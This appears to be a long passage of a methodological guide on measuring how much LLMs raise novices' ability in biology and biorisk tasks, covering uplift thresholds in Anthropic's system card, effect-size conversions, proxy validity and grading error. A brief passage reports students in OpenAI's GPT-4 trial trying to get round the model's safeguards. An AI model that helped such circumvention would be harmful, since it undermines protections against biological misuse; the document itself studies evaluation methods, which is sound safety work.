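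The alternative threshold, "raw uplift ≥ 0.8", is also impossible to reach when the control group scores 25%. If "raw uplift" means the difference between the two scores, the assisted group would have to score 105%. Epoch AI suggests that Anthropic may have divided the difference by the assisted group's score instead. The algebra supports this guess, because (m₁ − m₀) ÷ m₁ equals 1 − 1 ÷ (m₁ ÷ m₀), which is exactly 0.8 when the ratio m₁ ÷ m₀ is 5. On this reading, the alternative threshold is equivalent to the 5× threshold and has the same ceiling.

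Anthropic doesn't answer the objection in the documents where an answer would be most natural. Its card, as revised in September 2025, has the same thresholds and description of the trial. *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (Anthropic, 2025), published the same month, describes the trials but omits the multipliers, the thresholds and the range of scores. A later Anthropic card lists a virology uplift trial for a higher risk level in place of the planning trial, and results from a different task are unlikely to show how the old scale worked.

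The lower threshold can fail too, and more dangerously. If a better-informed control group had scored 36%, even a perfect score with Claude would have given a ratio just under 2.8, so any model would have counted as acceptable. The ratio is also sensitive to small changes in the control score. In a group of ten, one person scoring 25 points lower would have cut the control average from 25% to 22.5% and raised Opus 4's ratio to 2.8×.

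Another weakness of ratios of marks is that they depend on where the rubric's zero lies. Suppose 10 of the 100 marks were for something everyone did, such as handing in a complete document. Removing those marks would change the scores from 25 and 63 to 15 and 53. The difference would still be 38 marks, but the ratio would rise from 2.5 to 3.5.

A grade of 63% also does not mean a 63% chance of success. According to the card, every participant's plan had critical failures. If any one of these failures would have stopped a plan from working, no group produced a workable plan, and the ratio of success rates is undefined. The multiplier of 2.53 shows that the Opus 4 group earned more marks, but Anthropic says it is unsure how uplift in a test translates to the real world.

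For graded work like this, I would report the gain in marks and the share of the possible gain. The control score was 25%, so the largest possible gain was 75 points. Opus 4 raised the average by 38 points, or 51% of the possible gain, and Sonnet 4 raised it by 17, or 23%. Converting the scores to odds would be a mistake because they are marks, not success rates, and it could change the conclusion. The odds ratio for 63% against 25% is 5.1, so someone who made that conversion and read "5×" as an odds ratio would conclude that Opus 4 had crossed the upper threshold.

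### How recruitment changes a standardised difference

Researchers often use the standardised mean difference to compare studies whose tests have different scales. Dividing by the standard deviation removes the units, but it makes the result depend on who took part.

Suppose two teams use the same 100-mark test of repair planning, and the model raises everyone's score by 10 marks. The first team recruits students from a single engineering course, whose scores have a standard deviation of 10. The second recruits adults from the general public, whose scores have a standard deviation of 20. The first team therefore reports a standardised difference of 1.0 and the second reports 0.5. By a common rule of thumb, the first effect is "large" and the second "medium", although the gain was 10 marks in both groups.

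When two studies use the same test, it is better to compare the gains in marks. When the tests differ, reviewers can divide each gain by that test's standard deviation in a single reference population, provided that population has taken both tests. Otherwise, they should at least check whether one study recruited a much more varied group than the other.

Teams also choose different standard deviations to divide by. If AI helps some people much more than others, scores will be more spread out in the AI group. If AI raises the average score by 10 marks, and the standard deviation is 10 in the control group and 20 in the AI group, the standardised difference is 1.0 using the control group's standard deviation but 0.63 using the pooled standard deviation of both groups.

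In crossover studies, some researchers divide the average gain by the standard deviation of each person's change in score between the two conditions. People who do well without AI tend to do well with it, so these changes usually vary less than the scores. If the scores have a standard deviation of 20 in both conditions and a correlation of 0.8, the changes have a standard deviation of 12.6. A 10-mark gain then becomes an effect of 0.79 standard deviations instead of 0.5. To convert back, a reviewer can multiply the effect by √(2 × (1 − r)), where r is the correlation.

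The standardised difference in Anthropic's trial is uncertain because the spread is unclear. The card gives the scores as 25% ± 13% and 63% ± 13%, but its account of the trial doesn't explain the ±. If 13 is the standard deviation, the standardised difference for Opus 4 is 2.9. If 13 is half the width of a 95% confidence interval, the difference is about 2. If 13 is the standard error in groups of nine, the difference is about 1.0, although individual scores would then have to be mostly near 0% or 100%.

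### Converting one measure into another

Each conversion below is only as accurate as the assumption it relies on. In the table, OR is the odds ratio, RR is the risk ratio, and z(p) is the point on the standard normal distribution with a share p of the population below it.

| Conversion | Formula | Assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Odds ratio to risk ratio | RR = OR ÷ (1 − p₀ + p₀ × OR) | p₀ is the control rate for the same people and tasks as the odds ratio |
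| Risk ratio to risk difference | p₀ × (RR − 1) | The same |
| Odds ratio to standardised mean difference | ln(OR) × √3 ÷ π, or about 0.55 × ln(OR) | Success means passing a threshold on a continuous skill, which has a roughly bell-shaped (logistic) distribution and the same spread in both groups |
| Two success rates to standardised mean difference | z(p₁) − z(p₀) | The same, but with an exact bell curve |

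The last two conversions can reconcile the two hypothetical refrigerator trials, which should agree because the model raised everyone's skill by half a standard deviation in both. The odds ratios are 2.2 for the easy fault (50% to 69%) and 2.7 for the hard one (5% to 12.5%). The logistic formula converts these to standardised differences of 0.43 and 0.55, and the bell-curve formula gives 0.49 for both.

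The conversion works this well because the example was built to satisfy its assumption. In a real trial, people may fail through bad luck, or AI may help only those who were already close to succeeding. The formula will still produce a number, and a reader can't tell from the two success rates that it is wrong. A reviewer who combines converted and directly measured effects should therefore also check the result without the converted ones.

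Results about time need their own conversion because "faster" has several meanings. In the CORE-Bench study by Nadgir and colleagues, sessions without the coding agent lasted 2.11 times as long as sessions with it. This means 53% less time with the agent (1 − 1 ÷ 2.11), or 111% more work per hour. The safest conversion for every result is the time with AI divided by the time without it, which gives 0.47 here and 1.19 for the slowdown that Becker and colleagues found. Neither ratio can be converted into a difference in success rates.

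Reviewers often want to apply an effect to people with a different success rate from those in the trial, and the choice of measure then matters a great deal. Suppose 10,000 people attempt something at which 0.1% succeed without AI, which is 10 people. Here is what the overall result from Zhang and colleagues would predict if each measure stayed the same for this group:

- A risk ratio of 3.5 predicts 25 extra successes.
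- An odds ratio of 4.16 predicts 31 extra successes.
- A risk difference of 12 points predicts 1,200 extra successes.

The original trial doesn't show which measure would stay the same. The last prediction is hard to believe because the task is evidently much harder than the questions in the trial. But the other two predictions assume that AI helps proportionally as much with very hard tasks as with moderately hard ones.

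### What to report

A report can avoid most of these problems by giving the raw result in each group, one absolute measure and one relative measure, with confidence intervals where the study allows. Readers can calculate any other measure from the two raw rates, and seeing the absolute and relative measures together makes it harder to mistake a tiny gain for a large one. An adjusted odds ratio from a statistical model should appear alongside these numbers and be labeled as such.

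Here are four of the results discussed so far, reported in this way:

| Result | With AI | Without AI | Difference | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues, all benchmarks (adjusted) | about 17% | about 5% | 12 points | 3.5 |
| Anthropic, planning with Opus 4 (average marks) | 63% | 25% | 38 points | 2.5 |
| Hong and colleagues, cell culture | 68.8% | 55.3% | 13.6 points | 1.25 |
| Hong and colleagues, core sequence | 5.2% | 6.6% | −1.4 points | 0.79 |

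The first and third rows bear on the suggestion that AI helps much more with digital work than with laboratory work. In percentage points, the gain in cell culture was about the same as the gain on the biology questions, although the cell-culture result could be due to chance. The ratios look very different, but cell culture could not have reached a ratio of 3.5, because more than half the control group succeeded, which limited the ratio to 1.8. The logistic formula gives standardised effects of 0.79 for the questions and 0.32 for cell culture. The digital effect is larger on this scale, but by much less than the headline figures of 4.16 and "no significant difference" would suggest.

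The comparison with the core sequence depends less on the choice of measure. Success was rare without AI in both studies, so neither ratio was near its ceiling. The intervals around the two ratios, 2.4 to 5.3 and 0.24 to 2.62, overlap slightly. But if the true ratios were equal, chance would produce a gap this large only about one time in fifty. Changing the scale does not remove this disagreement, so it probably comes from differences between the tasks the two groups of novices had to do.

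## Judge how well the proxy stands for the real task

The two biology trials from February 2026, the digital one by Zhang and colleagues and the laboratory one by Hong and colleagues, still disagree after we put their results on a common scale. Both used proxy tasks to measure how much LLMs help untrained people with biology. To explain the disagreement, we need to know how the proxies differed and how closely each one resembles the real task.

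### Why the two trials might disagree

The models probably don't explain the gap, because they should have favoured the laboratory trial. Participants there used models without safety filters, and got GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 when these came out in August 2025. Many people in the digital trial used somewhat older models with ordinary safeguards. The other main differences could all have contributed:

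| Difference | Digital trial | Laboratory trial |
|---|---|---|
| Kind of work | Answering questions and writing code | Physical work, with some planning and analysis |
| Who framed the problem | An expert, in a written question | The novice, who received only a goal |
| What a web search could find | Very little on some tests, by design | Videos and guides to standard techniques |
| Time | Up to 13 hours per task | 156 hours shared between the tasks |
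| Attempts | One final answer | Unlimited |
| Participants | Ten people from mostly non-scientific fields and 47 programmers, some with experience of testing LLMs | 153 people, mostly undergraduates, with four hours of LLM training |
| Main outcome | Accuracy on separate tasks | Completion of three tasks by the same person |

The results for individual tasks don't fit very well with the most obvious explanation, which is hands-on skill. Hong and colleagues suggest that novices may learn laboratory skills better from a demonstration than from text. But the LLM group had its largest lead in cell culture, which depends on careful handling and on judging cells by eye. Molecular cloning involved more work on a screen, and there the models' wrong answers held people back. In the digital trial, Long-Form Virology was the exercise closest in subject to the laboratory work and the only benchmark where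 LLMs brought no significant gain. These comparisons are weak evidence against a simple divide between digital and physical work, because the cell-culture lead could be chance and the virology exercise had about 15 participants.

The framing of the problem may matter more. A novice in the digital trial could paste an expert's question into a model, and 80.5% of those with LLMs reported getting direct answers to key questions. In the laboratory, a novice had to notice that something was wrong, describe it and judge the reply. Hong and colleagues think many novices lack the knowledge to do this. Their explanation fits how opinions changed during the trial. Between weeks 2 and 8, LLM users came to believe the models were helping them less, while people without LLMs became more convinced the models would have helped.

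The control groups also differed in how easily they could find answers online. According to Epoch AI, the Virology Capabilities Test was meant to contain questions that the internet could not answer. Novices with only the internet scored 5% on it, whereas 55% of the control group in the laboratory succeeded at cell culture. Both laboratory groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single LLM. An LLM can help more when the alternative is almost useless, so some of the gap may reflect how useful web search was rather than how useful the models were.

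Lack of practice with LLMs is another possible explanation. In the laboratory trial, some people hardly used the models, while the heaviest user used 1.4 million tokens (the fragments of text that LLMs process). Heavier users were not clearly more successful at cell culture, but this is weak evidence against the explanation because people who are struggling may ask for more help.

The two trials differ in all seven ways at once, so almost any division of the gap among the seven would fit the results. Separating these explanations would take experiments that change one thing at a time. For example, researchers could randomly give some laboratory participants a technician who carries out their written instructions. If LLMs helped only the people with a technician, hands-on skill would be the obstacle. Researchers could test the effect of framing by randomly giving some participants a list of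 questions written by an expert. Zhang and colleagues say that how their findings carry over to the laboratory is an urgent open question.

### One step and the whole project

The difference in outcomes could produce much of the gap even if LLMs were equally useful in both trials. Suppose a project has five steps, and people must pass each one before they can attempt the next. Without AI, 40% of people pass step 1, and half of those who attempt each later step pass it. The share who complete the project is 0.4 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 2.5%. AI could change this in several ways:

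| Effect of AI | Step 1 | Later steps | Completion | Ratio to no AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 40% | 50% each | 2.5% | 1.0 |
| Doubles success on step 1 | 80% | 50% each | 5.0% | 2.0 |
| Multiplies success on every step by 1.15 | 46% | 57.5% each | 5.0% | 2.0 |
| Multiplies success on every step by 1.2 | 48% | 60% each | 6.2% | 2.5 |
| Doubles success on step 1, halves it on step 2 | 80% | 25%, then 50% each | 2.5% | 1.0 |

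The ratio for the whole project is the product of the ratios for its steps, so a large gain on one step can have the same effect as a small gain on all of them. A test of one step measures only one of those ratios.

The required trial size also varies widely. At the usual 5% significance threshold, a test of step 1 alone would need about 23 people per group for an 80% chance of detecting the rise from 40% to 80%, but about 1,070 per group for the rise from 40% to 46%, even though both models double the project's completion rate. A trial of the whole project would need about 900 per group to detect either model's effect. For the same model, a small test of one step could easily show a large, significant gain while a trial of the whole project with 75 people per group showed no significant difference.

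Multiplying the ratios gives only a rough estimate of the effect on completing a real project. People can retry a step, and those who pass one step tend to be better at the next. The people who reach a late step with AI may also be less able than those who reach it without, because AI has helped some weaker people get that far.

### From a score to a claim about ability

A weak proxy can still support a modest claim. In *Measurement to Meaning*, Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues (2025) distinguish claims about a criterion, which researchers can measure directly, from claims about a construct, which they can't. In their example, an AI system's success on International Mathematical Olympiad problems is reasonable evidence that it can also answer linear algebra questions from a textbook, because both require similar techniques. It is much weaker evidence that the system reasons about mathematics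 as well as a human expert.

They suggest asking three questions about any claim:

1. Is it about a criterion or a construct?
2. Is it about the same thing that the researchers measured, or something else?
3. Does it follow directly from the measurement, or does it depend on a construct in between? For example, someone might argue that olympiad scores show mathematical reasoning, and that mathematical reasoning will lead to good answers on the textbook questions.

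The further a claim is from the measurement, the more evidence it needs. Zhang and colleagues measured directly that novices with LLMs answered more of the test questions correctly. To claim that novices would also do better on new questions of the same kind, we need to know that the test questions are a fair sample of that kind. Zhang and colleagues also suggest that LLMs may be lowering the barrier of "specialized expertise and tacit technical knowledge" to biological weapons. This claim about a construct needs evidence that people who answer such questions with an LLM can also do the work the questions are about.

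Hong and colleagues also go beyond their evidence when they conclude that their trial shows a gap between benchmarks and real-world usefulness. They directly measured how many novices completed a set of simplified tasks in eight weeks. Those tasks were also a proxy, and they never gave participants a benchmark.

Some biology tests are closer to the real task than others. Epoch AI considers the Virology Capabilities Test more informative about risk than LAB-Bench because it covers practical troubleshooting. In one part of LAB-Bench, models have to find errors that its designers planted in published protocols, but in practice a person could look up the correct version. Epoch AI also argues that low scores are more informative than high ones, because a model that does badly on these tests probably adds little risk, while one that does well may still be unable to help someone with the rest of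 the work.

### What 445 benchmarks leave undone

Many benchmark designers do not provide the evidence needed to support a claim about a construct. *Measuring what Matters* reviewed 445 articles that introduced a new or substantially changed benchmark, all published between 2018 and 2024 at six leading conferences on machine learning and language processing. A keyword search narrowed 46,114 articles from these conferences to 2,189, and an LLM screened those down to 522. A team of 29 experts read the 522, selected the final 445, and answered a fixed list of questions about each.

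The review ends with eight recommendations. The table lists them with the most relevant figures and a question a reviewer could ask about an uplift study.

| Recommendation | What the reviewers found | Question for an uplift study |
|---|---|---|
| Define what the test measures | 21.8% gave no definition, and 47.8% of the definitions given were contested | Does "uplift" mean better answers, better plans or finished work? |
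| Measure only that | 21.1% required answers in a special format, which can be hard in itself | Does the score also depend on writing style or fluent English? |
| Choose representative tasks | At least 27.0% used tasks partly because they were easy to obtain | Why these tasks and not others? |
| Acknowledge the limits of reused data | 42.6% reused material from other benchmarks | Did someone design the task for another purpose? |
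| Prepare for contamination | – | Could the model or the participants have seen the answers? |
| Use statistics to compare models | 84.0% reported no uncertainty estimates or statistical tests | How uncertain is the effect? |
| Analyse the errors | – | Did people fail for reasons that would matter outside the study? |
| Justify the test's validity | 46.6% gave no evidence for it | What links success here to success at the real task? |

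Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks. The reviewers use AIME, a mathematics competition, to show how a borrowed test can mislead. AIME bans calculators, so its questions use numbers that are easy to work with by hand. A model's score on those questions would not predict how well it handles larger numbers, which are difficult for LLMs.

Contamination also affects uplift studies. In Zhang and colleagues' study, a few participants found questions from Humanity's Last Exam and LAB-Bench online, and the team stopped collecting data on Humanity's Last Exam early.

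The percentages are approximate. Most articles had one main reviewer, and when reviewers coded 46 articles twice, their agreement was only moderate (0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect). The review also left out tests that companies released without peer review and tests published in specialist journals, so the figures may not hold for the biology tests that developers use. An article may also describe a good test without giving evidence of its validity.

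### How medicine checks a substitute outcome

Medical researchers also often use proxies when the outcome they care about is slow or expensive to measure. These surrogate outcomes, such as blood pressure in place of heart attacks, allow trials to be shorter and smaller. Surrogates can mislead, and *Why clinical trial outcomes fail to translate into benefits for patients* gives the diabetes drug rosiglitazone as an example. It lowered blood glucose in a well-run trial, but European regulators later took it off the market over its risks to the heart. The article also cites an analysis of 626 trials in which 17% had a surrogate as their main outcome, and only a third of those discussed whether it was valid.

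A surrogate must pass two tests. Individuals who do well on the surrogate must also do well on the real outcome, and treatments that improve the surrogate must also improve the real outcome. *Reading, Conducting, and Developing Systematic Review and Individual Patient Data Meta-Analyses* explains that researchers can check the first in a single trial but need several trials to check the second.

Scores on a proxy could easily correlate with success at the real task across individuals without showing whether an LLM helps with that task. Suppose that people who score well on a written biology test also tend to succeed in the laboratory, because both take care and patience. An LLM that supplies the written answers will raise everyone's test score, but it won't make anyone more careful or patient in the laboratory.

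In medicine, trials with surrogate outcomes tend to report larger effects. *Comparison of treatment effect sizes from pivotal and postapproval trials* examined drugs that the US Food and Drug Administration had approved based on surrogates. The trials behind the approvals reported larger effects than three later trials that measured outcomes that matter directly to patients. Three trials is a very small sample, and the later trials rarely tested exactly the same treatment against the same control.

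The article also cites a larger comparison of trials that leading medical journals published in 2005 and 2006. The 84 trials with surrogate outcomes had an average odds ratio of 0.51, compared with 0.76 for the 101 trials with patient-relevant outcomes (lower is better, because the outcomes were harmful). After adjustment for differences between the trials, the surrogate effects were still larger by a factor of 1.46 (95% interval 1.05 to 2.04). We can't simply divide an AI study's result by 1.46, because the trials tested different treatments for different diseases. But the comparison gives us good reason to expect that effects on convenient outcomes will often be larger than effects on the outcomes that matter.

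### How many paired trials AI would need

To validate a digital test as a proxy for laboratory work, researchers would need trials that each measure the effect of AI access on both. They could then check whether trials with larger effects on the test also have larger effects in the laboratory. The two February trials each measured only one of these effects, so they cannot be used for this comparison.

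If the true correlation across trials were 0.6, researchers would need about 20 paired trials for an 80% chance of showing that it is above zero. Even then, the 95% interval would run from about 0.2 to 0.8. For comparison, Paskov and colleagues' interviews covered only 16 uplift studies across all subjects.

Even twenty trials might be too few to show whether a proxy stands for the real outcome. *Evaluating the basis for use of advanced stage as a surrogate endpoint* (Sasieni, Brentnall and Duffy, 2026) reports simulated trials of cancer screening, in which the surrogate was the number of cancers found at an advanced stage and the real outcome was deaths from cancer. The correlation across trials was only 0.61 when screening saved lives entirely by reducing advanced cancers, and it was still 0.41 when screening reduced advanced cancers but saved no lives. Telling those two correlations apart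 would take about 110 trials. Three reviews of real screening trials, covering 33, 39 and 57 trials, reached quite different conclusions about whether the surrogate works.

AI models also change, so a proxy that worked for last year's models may fail for this year's. *Validity Threats for Foundation Model Research* (König, Pawelczyk and colleagues, 2026) describes methods that estimate a model's benchmark score from a small part of the benchmark. These methods save money, but they fail for the most capable models, which matter most for safety decisions.

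Sasieni and colleagues recommend relying less on correlations and more on evidence about why a surrogate should work. In their example, the surrogate is the share of people who attend screening. Higher attendance could go with fewer deaths across similar trials, but a new trial could have excellent attendance and still save few lives because of long delays before diagnosis. Hours of LLM use could fail as a proxy in the same way if a new model gave confident wrong answers and people kept using it.

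For AI, this means finding out which steps of the real task a test covers, whether success on those steps depends on the same skills, and what could still stop people afterwards. It would also help to run a trial in which each group uses a different model and everyone does both the digital test and the laboratory task. Five models and a control group would yield five pairs of results. Because the pairs would share a control group and a setting, they would provide less evidence than five separate trials, but they would also cost much less.

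### Proxies can err in both directions

A proxy that omits hands-on skill, equipment or persistence usually overstates what people could achieve outside the study. Whether it also overstates the effect of AI depends on how much AI helps with the missing part, and on how we measure the effect.

Suppose AI raises the completion rate in a fully equipped laboratory from 5% to 10%, but only one person in ten could obtain the equipment. If AI doesn't help people obtain it, the real rates are 0.5% and 1%. The ratio is still 2, but the difference has fallen from 5 percentage points to half a point. If AI also doubles the chance of obtaining the equipment, the real rates are 0.5% and 2%, and the ratio is 4. In that case, the laboratory trial understated the ratio because it left out the step of obtaining the equipment.

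Readers can also give too much weight to a part of the real task that the proxy leaves out. Epoch AI found that virologists don't seem to consider hands-on skill much more important than other obstacles, though sceptics of AI-assisted bioweapons often stress it. Many people also already have access to a laboratory.

Short trials with unpractised users tend to underestimate uplift. Epoch AI notes that a real attempt could last much longer than a study and involve more determined people. A study that tests only one pathway to a goal can also miss uplift on other pathways, as one practitioner told Paskov and colleagues.

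A single study can contain errors in both directions. Hong and colleagues provided a stocked laboratory, which made success easier, but they also stopped after eight weeks and barred participants from studying the tasks at home. We can't assume these errors cancel out. A reviewer should list each difference from the real task, ideally before the results are in, and say which way it probably moves the result, and by how much if there is any evidence. Paskov and colleagues also suggest asking subject experts and decision-makers beforehand how good the proxy is, and registering what each possible result would mean.

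### People as proxies

The same reasoning applies when students stand in for attackers. Whether AI would change both groups' results by a similar amount matters much more than whether the groups would get the same scores.

A trial with students could understate what AI makes possible for attackers, because a student paid by the hour may give up on a problem that a determined attacker would work on for a year. The trial could also overstate it, because students work openly, with safety staff nearby and no need to hide what they buy. An attacker who has to work in secret might get much less out of the same advice.

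Cost forces similar compromises in harmless research. One practitioner interviewed by Paskov and colleagues studied AI in legal work with law students because practising lawyers were too expensive. Students know less law, so they may gain more than lawyers from a model that explains the basics, but less from one that makes subtle mistakes, because they are less likely to notice them.

Researchers can partly check a proxy population by testing whether the effect varies with a trait that differs between the proxy and target populations. Hong and colleagues found no clear sign that the effect of LLMs on cell culture depended on reasoning ability, experience of biology or experience with LLMs. This is only weak evidence that these traits don't matter, because detecting a difference between two equal-sized subgroups takes about four times as many people as detecting an overall effect of the same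 size, and the trial was already too small to reliably detect most of its overall effects. Recruiting groups that differ widely in the trait would be a stronger check. Researchers can do this for practice with AI, but not for the intent to cause harm, since they cannot recruit attackers.

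## Allow for measurement error and small samples

Even when a proxy represents the real task well, a trial can give the wrong result because graders make mistakes, test items are faulty, or too few people take part. To judge how much an error matters, we need to know whether it is random or systematic, and whether it affects both arms or only one.

Random error raises some scores and lowers others, so it tends to average out over many people. Systematic error moves scores in one direction, so a larger trial measures the wrong value more precisely. If graders give everyone 5 marks too many, the difference between the arms is still correct. If they do this only in the AI arm, the trial will show a gain of 5 marks even if the AI has no effect.

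| Source of error | Kind | Where it acts | Usual effect on the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Graders who mark inconsistently | Random | Both arms | Shrinks the standardised difference |
| Graders who favour long or fluent answers | Systematic | Mostly the AI arm | Makes AI look more useful |
| Faulty test items, such as a wrong answer key | Systematic | Usually both arms | Shrinks the difference in success rates |
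| Variation between runs of the same model | Random | AI arm, or tests of the model alone | Makes the estimate less certain |
| Refusals scored as failures | Systematic | AI arm, or tests of the model alone | Makes AI look less useful |

### Graders who pass failures and fail successes

Suppose a grader passes a share s of the true successes and a share f of the true failures. If the true success rate is p, the success rate we observe is:

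p* = s·p + f·(1 − p)

The first term counts the successes that the grader passed, and the second counts the failures that slipped through. Here are two trials with a grader who passes 90% of true successes (s = 0.9) and, in most cases, 5% of true failures (f = 0.05):

| Trial | True rates (without AI, with AI) | Observed rates | True ratio | Observed ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same grading in both arms | 5%, 20% | 9.25%, 22% | 4.0 | 2.4 |
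| f rises to 0.15 in the AI arm | 5%, 5% | 9.25%, 18.75% | 1.0 | 2.0 |

In the first trial, a fairly good grader still makes enough errors to hide much of a large effect. Of every 1,000 people in the control arm, 50 truly succeed and 950 fail. The grader passes 45 of the successes and about 48 of the failures, so more than half of the passes are mistakes. These errors distort the difference in success rates less than they distort the ratio, because they only multiply the difference by s − f, which reduces it from 15 percentage points to 12.75.

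The same grader can also understate a success rate. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) shows that imperfect grading overstates low success rates and understates high ones. The errors cancel out when the true success rate is f ÷ (f + 1 − s), which is 33% for this grader.

The second trial is more worrying because the AI has no effect on whether people succeed. People in the AI arm hand in fluent text that makes bad answers look good, so the grader passes three times as many of their failures as in the other arm. With about 210 people per arm, this trial would have an 80% chance of finding a statistically significant benefit that doesn't exist.

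Hiding which arm an answer came from doesn't solve this problem, because the grader can still see the fluent text. A version of it arose in the GPT-4 trial described in OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024). The graders did not know who had used the model, but people with GPT-4 tended to write longer answers and scored higher for completeness. OpenAI suggests that people who search the web may find a detail and not write it down. The higher scores could therefore reflect how much people wrote rather than how much they found out.

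### Correcting for grading errors

If we know s and f, we can solve the equation for the true success rate:

p = (p* − f) ÷ (s − f)

Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978, and *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) describes it as the classic way to estimate how common something is from an imperfect test. For the first trial, the correction recovers the true rates of 5% and 20%.

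We have to estimate s and f by having experts re-mark a sample of answers. Suppose they find 100 true failures in the sample, and the grader had passed 5 of them. The estimate of f is 5%, but its 95% interval runs from about 2% to 11%. If f is really 2%, the corrected ratio is 2.8, and if f is 9%, the ratio is 52. At 11%, the corrected success rate in the control arm is negative. The corrected difference stays between 14 and 16 points for all of these values. When success is rare, correcting the difference is safer than correcting the ratio.

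The re-marked sample needs answers from both arms, because a single correction for the whole trial assumes that the grader treats both arms alike. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, tested this assumption on LLMs that grade other LLMs' answers. Grader quality here is s − f, which is 1 for a perfect grader and 0 for one whose verdicts carry no information. On a set of biology questions, Mistral Large scored 0.38 when grading answers from Qwen 2.5, but only 0.09 when grading answers from Gemma 3. In one comparison on these questions, a shared correction gave a confident result in favour of the less accurate model.

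Corrections go badly wrong with poor graders because the formula divides by s − f. A small mismatch between the arms becomes about 1.2 times as large when s − f is 0.85, but ten times as large when it is 0.1. Fiedler found in simulations that applying the same correction to every arm could do more harm than no correction. Reviewers should therefore ask for s and f in each arm, and leave the results uncorrected if s − f is very low or differs clearly between the arms.

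Few studies publish these numbers. Studies more commonly report how often two graders agree, which can be misleading. If only 5% of plans succeed, a grader who fails every plan will agree with a perfect grader 95% of the time without identifying any successes. Statistics such as Cohen's kappa allow for this by measuring agreement beyond chance, with 0 for chance-level agreement and 1 for perfect agreement.

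*Measurement Without Validity* (Caban, 2026) cites a comparison of automated graders with two human annotators. The humans agreed with each other at a kappa of 0.84. A grader that looked for certain strings of text had a kappa of 0.05, close to chance. A single LLM reached 0.57 and a panel of three reached 0.43, so adding more LLM graders did not improve agreement with the humans.

High agreement doesn't rule out systematic error. Two graders who overrate fluent writing equally will agree and both be wrong. A rule-based grader can be perfectly consistent and still make absurd mistakes. In Caban's example, a grader that checks for the word "Paris" would accept "Paris is not the capital; Madrid is" as an answer to a question about the capital of France.

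It is also better to prevent grading errors than to correct for them later. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* advises researchers to remove identifying details from the answers, shuffle them, and use graders who have no other role in the study. They should also check that the graders stay consistent over time. A rubric that gives marks only for specific content would do more than these steps to limit the effect of fluent writing on scores.

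### Repeated runs and refusals

A model can succeed at a task once and fail at it the next time. In an extreme example from *SaaS-Bench* (2026), a test of AI agents on business software, a Qwen model scored 0.80 on its first run of an expense reimbursement task and 0.10 on its third, while a Gemini model scored 0.10 twice and then 0.70. Qwen would have ranked far above Gemini if the test had used only the first run, but using only the third would have reversed the order.

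Variation on single tasks only partly cancels out over a whole benchmark. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) collected 60,000 runs of coding agents on SWE-bench Verified, which tests whether agents can fix real software problems. An agent's score varied by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points depending on the run. The standard deviation was above 1.5 points even at temperature 0, a setting meant to remove most of the randomness from a model's output.

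If the score from a single run has a standard deviation of 1.5 points, the difference between the scores of two equally good agents has a standard deviation of about 2.1 points. Chance alone will then often produce a gap of 2 or 3 points, which is as large as many published improvements. If each agent's score is the average of five runs, the standard deviation of the difference falls to about 0.9. More runs do not reduce the error from a small or unrepresentative set of tasks.

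The number of runs needed depends on what is being compared. For one set of coding experiments, *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026) estimates that detecting the benefit of upgrading a model would take about 21 runs of each version. It estimates that telling apart agents built on the same model would take roughly 39 to 113 runs of each.

Refusals are a different problem because they always push the score down. If a model would succeed at 60% of tasks but refuses 30% of them at random, it will score 42%. That score is accurate for the public version but too low for the same model without safeguards.

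OpenAI's trial shows how refusals can distort a comparison between two groups. OpenAI gave experts a research version of GPT-4 that answered dangerous questions directly, while students used the standard version. About 10% of the students' conversations included a refusal, compared with about 1% of the experts'. Students also spent time trying to get round the safeguards. GPT-4 improved the experts' accuracy by more than the students', but the two groups used different versions, so we can't conclude that experts would benefit more from the same model.

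Even counting refusals involved measurement error. A text search found refusals in 30 of the students' conversations and 3 of the experts', a ratio of ten to one. When OpenAI had GPT-4 look for refusals and technical errors, it flagged 28 responses from students and 17 from experts, a ratio of less than two to one.

### Unreliable scores shrink standardised differences

Random error in graded scores, unlike in pass-or-fail results, doesn't change the expected difference between the averages. But it spreads individual scores more widely, which shrinks the standardised mean difference.

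Reliability is the share of the variation in scores that reflects real differences between people. If reliability is 0.64, the standard deviation of people's true scores is √0.64, or 0.8, times that of their observed scores. This gives:

observed standardised difference = true standardised difference × √reliability

The planning scores used earlier had a gap of 8 marks and a standard deviation of 16, so the observed standardized difference was 0.5. If the reliability is 0.64, the standard deviation without random error would be 12.8 marks, and the corrected difference is 8 ÷ 12.8, or 0.63. A second study with the same 8-mark gain and the same true spread but a reliability of 0.9 would report 0.59, and the two studies would seem to disagree only because the first had noisier grading.

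The correction can easily do more harm than good when the reliability is uncertain. If two graders marked only 20 plans in common, an estimated reliability of 0.64 would have a 95% interval from about 0.28 to 0.84. The corrected difference could then be anywhere from 0.54 to 0.95, even before allowing for the size of the trial.

Using a reliability estimate from another study is also risky, because reliability depends on who took part. Suppose random error has a standard deviation of 8 marks. Among members of the public whose scores have a standard deviation of 20, reliability is 1 − 64/400, or 0.84. Among students whose scores have a standard deviation of 10, it is 1 − 64/100, or 0.36, even with the same test and graders. A reviewer who used the public's reliability to correct the students' result would raise it by 9% instead of the correct 67%.

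Agreement between graders captures only part of the random error, because it leaves out whether a task happened to suit someone or they were having a good day. Reviewers should therefore report the uncorrected difference first, then show the corrected one for a range of plausible reliabilities. They should multiply both ends of the confidence interval by the same factor as the estimate, because the correction makes an effect larger without adding evidence that it exists.

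Some scoring rules add random error. In OpenAI's trial, a participant who missed an early step got no credit for getting later steps right (Walsh, 2024, *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*). Someone with an 80% chance of getting each of ten steps right would average 8 points, with a standard deviation of 1.3, if each step earned one point. If scoring stopped at the first mistake, they would average 3.6, with a standard deviation of 3.3. The stricter rule may be more realistic, since a real project can fail at its first mistake, but researchers would need more people or more tasks to get the same precision.

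### Do errors at each stage multiply?

Agent tests often have several stages at which something can go wrong. Someone has to create the tasks, a program may play the part of the user, and a grader judges the result. Caban argues that the losses at these stages multiply, and proposes an upper limit on the validity of the whole test:

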